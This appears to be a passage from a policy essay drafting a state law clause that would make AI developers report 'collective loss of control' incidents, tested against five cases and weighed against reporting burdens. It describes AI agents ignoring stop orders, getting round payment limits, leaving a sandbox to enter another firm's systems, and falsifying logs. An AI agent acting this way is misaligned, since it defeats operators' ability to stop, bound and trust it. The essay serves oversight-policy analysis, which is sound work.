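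A law could, for example, require a developer to report a collective loss of control to the state within 72 hours of having reason to believe that agents running on its model took part. It could define a collective loss of control as an event, or a group of related events, that involves two or more AI agents and meets two conditions. The first is that an agent kept acting for more than ten minutes after an authorised person ordered it to stop, an agent crossed or got round a limit that its developer or user had recorded in advance, or outside safety equipment had to interrupt the agents. The second is that a person was injured, an agent entered a computer system without the system owner's permission, or total losses exceeded $10 million. Events would be related if one led to another, or if agents running on the same model behaved in the same way within 180 days, whether or not anyone planned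 it. A developer would have to report only what it knows about its own model, but the state could then require a report from the developer of any other model involved.

The test in paragraph 2(a) uses facts that someone can look up, such as the time of a stop order, the settings of a sandbox or a grid operator's record of a tripped switch, so nobody has to decide what an agent intended. The ten-minute limit is arbitrary, and a legislature might choose another after seeing the results of shutdown drills.

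Paragraph 3 replaces the single-incident requirement. It restores part of the phrase "scheme, or course of conduct", which California's legislature deleted, but does not require that anyone devised a scheme.

The duty falls on the developer because the developer is often the only company that can see a pattern. A business that loses $150,000 to a false invoice cannot know that 9,999 others have lost the same amount. The clause has no computing threshold, so it also applies to developers of smaller models.

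### The clause applied to five cases

In the harmless case, an office uses 30 AI agents to book its meeting rooms. After a software update, the agents start moving one another's bookings. The manager orders them to stop, but they carry on for 25 minutes, until someone restarts the server. The office loses about $2,500 worth of working time.

| Case | Evidence of lost control | Consequence | Reportable? |
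|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of one model | 600 agents ignored a stop order | $1.3 billion in lost data | Yes |
| Five developers, one outage | One agent defied an order, and safety equipment tripped | 60 people dead or seriously injured | Yes, by all five |
| Ten thousand small losses | The agents got round a payment limit | $1.5 billion in total | Yes |
| Obedient agents | None | 80 patients seriously harmed | No |
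| Meeting rooms | The agents ignored a stop order for 25 minutes | $2,500 | No |

The clause would also cover the Hugging Face breach, because the agents left their sandbox and entered another company's systems without permission.

The false invoices are covered only because of the words "or got round". Every payment was below the limit, so without those words a developer could argue that no agent had crossed it. The words also require an official to consider what a limit was for, as "evading" already does, but this is easier to judge here because the limit is written down.

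The clause misses the insulin shortage because every agent obeyed its hospital. A legislature could cover the shortage by asking whether "the activity continued" after a stop order, instead of whether "an agent kept acting", since the panic buying went on after one hospital switched off its agent. The same change would cover the 40 agents that pick up one another's unfinished work. But it would also cover a price war in which a retailer orders its agent to stop cutting prices and its rivals' agents carry on. The retailers' combined losses could soon pass $10 million, yet price wars are usually good for customers, and no state office needs a report on each one. The narrower wording is probably better, and the shortage can be left to health officials, who can ration insulin.

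The aggregation rule can also make harmless events reportable. If the same faulty update reached 5,000 offices and each lost $2,500, the total would be $12.5 million and the developer would have to report the muddled meetings. Counting only losses above $10,000 per victim would exclude these losses and still include the false invoices. But it would also exclude the losses if agents wrongly took $50 from each of ten million people, a total of $500 million. Any such floor excludes some widespread small harms along with trivial ones, so letting a regulator adjust it would be more useful than having the legislature choose the right amount once.

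The unauthorised entry condition may also be too broad. Two AI booking agents restricted to their own company's calendars might open another firm's calendar through a link that someone sent by mistake. They would have crossed a recorded limit and entered a system without permission, so the developer would have to report the incident to the state even though the agents had only opened a calendar.

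### A flood of reports

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns about reporting duties. Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks on critical infrastructure in 2022, and four years later "reportable incident" still had no settled definition. A broad rule about AI agents could have the same problem, and officials might miss a serious report among hundreds about minor calendar errors.

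The state could probably handle reports of incidents that occur in tests. If six developers each reported 80 incidents a year, roughly the number that California says OpenAI has admitted, the state would receive about nine reports a week. Agents that customers already use could produce far more incidents, though nobody knows how many.

Arnold and Llerena suggest keeping most reports short and letting developers report less urgent events periodically. If a quick report would interfere with stopping the problem, the developer could send a simple notice first and a fuller account later. California's proposed 48-hour deadline would work badly with a much longer list of incidents unless the state also adopted something like this, because a developer that has just lost control of its agents should spend those two days regaining it.

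The Institute also objects that there are no agreed methods for evaluating loss of control, and that it is a poor solution to have a federal agency develop them with the companies it measures. This objection is strong against rules based on what a model might do, but weaker against a rule based on events. An official doesn't need an agreed way to measure an agent's capabilities to check whether it stopped within ten minutes. The official does need accurate logs, and agents have falsified logs before.

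### Discouraged testing

If a failed test can lead to a report, a company may prefer to run fewer tests. Arnold and Llerena argue that the law should prevent this by setting minimum requirements for testing. They would also let companies combine and anonymize some reports.

The suit against OpenAI makes this objection harder to dismiss, since the figure of more than 80 incidents reportedly comes from the company's own reports. Other developers may conclude that candid reports will be used against them. The US aviation regulator partly solves a similar problem by generally waiving penalties for pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations to a programme run by NASA. A state could likewise promise not to penalize a developer for an honest report, while remaining free to penalize it for what investigators later found independently. The state would give up some evidence but would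 hear about more incidents.

### Duties on companies that can't see the whole

A developer may not know that its agents helped cause a blackout, like the developer of the smelter's agent in the five-developer case. Paragraph 4 of the clause deals with this by having each developer report only its own part. Once the charging network's developer reported, the state could ask the other four for their accounts and combine all five.

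The cost might still fall unevenly. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, warns that OpenAI's proposed monitoring duties would burden smaller developers and could form a "moat" around established ones. OpenAI has acknowledged that its own new safeguards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Kimura also thinks such protections may be needed. A duty to report costs much less than a duty to monitor every training run, so his objection applies more to OpenAI's request than to the illustrative clause.

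However, the clause favors developers that know little about how their models are used. A developer that keeps no records of its customers' agents will rarely have reason to believe that they took part in an incident, and one that has published its model's weights may not be able to keep such records. A legislature could require the companies that run the agents to keep logs and to notify the developer of serious failures. Three thousand hospitals would then have a new duty, though a small one for those whose software already keeps logs.

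Some of the missing records may also be abroad. Arnold and Llerena note that Article 78(5) of the AI Act allows the European Commission and EU member states to share confidential information with countries outside the EU under confidentiality agreements. If three of the five developers had reported the outage only in Brussels, American officials could get the rest of the evidence through such an agreement.
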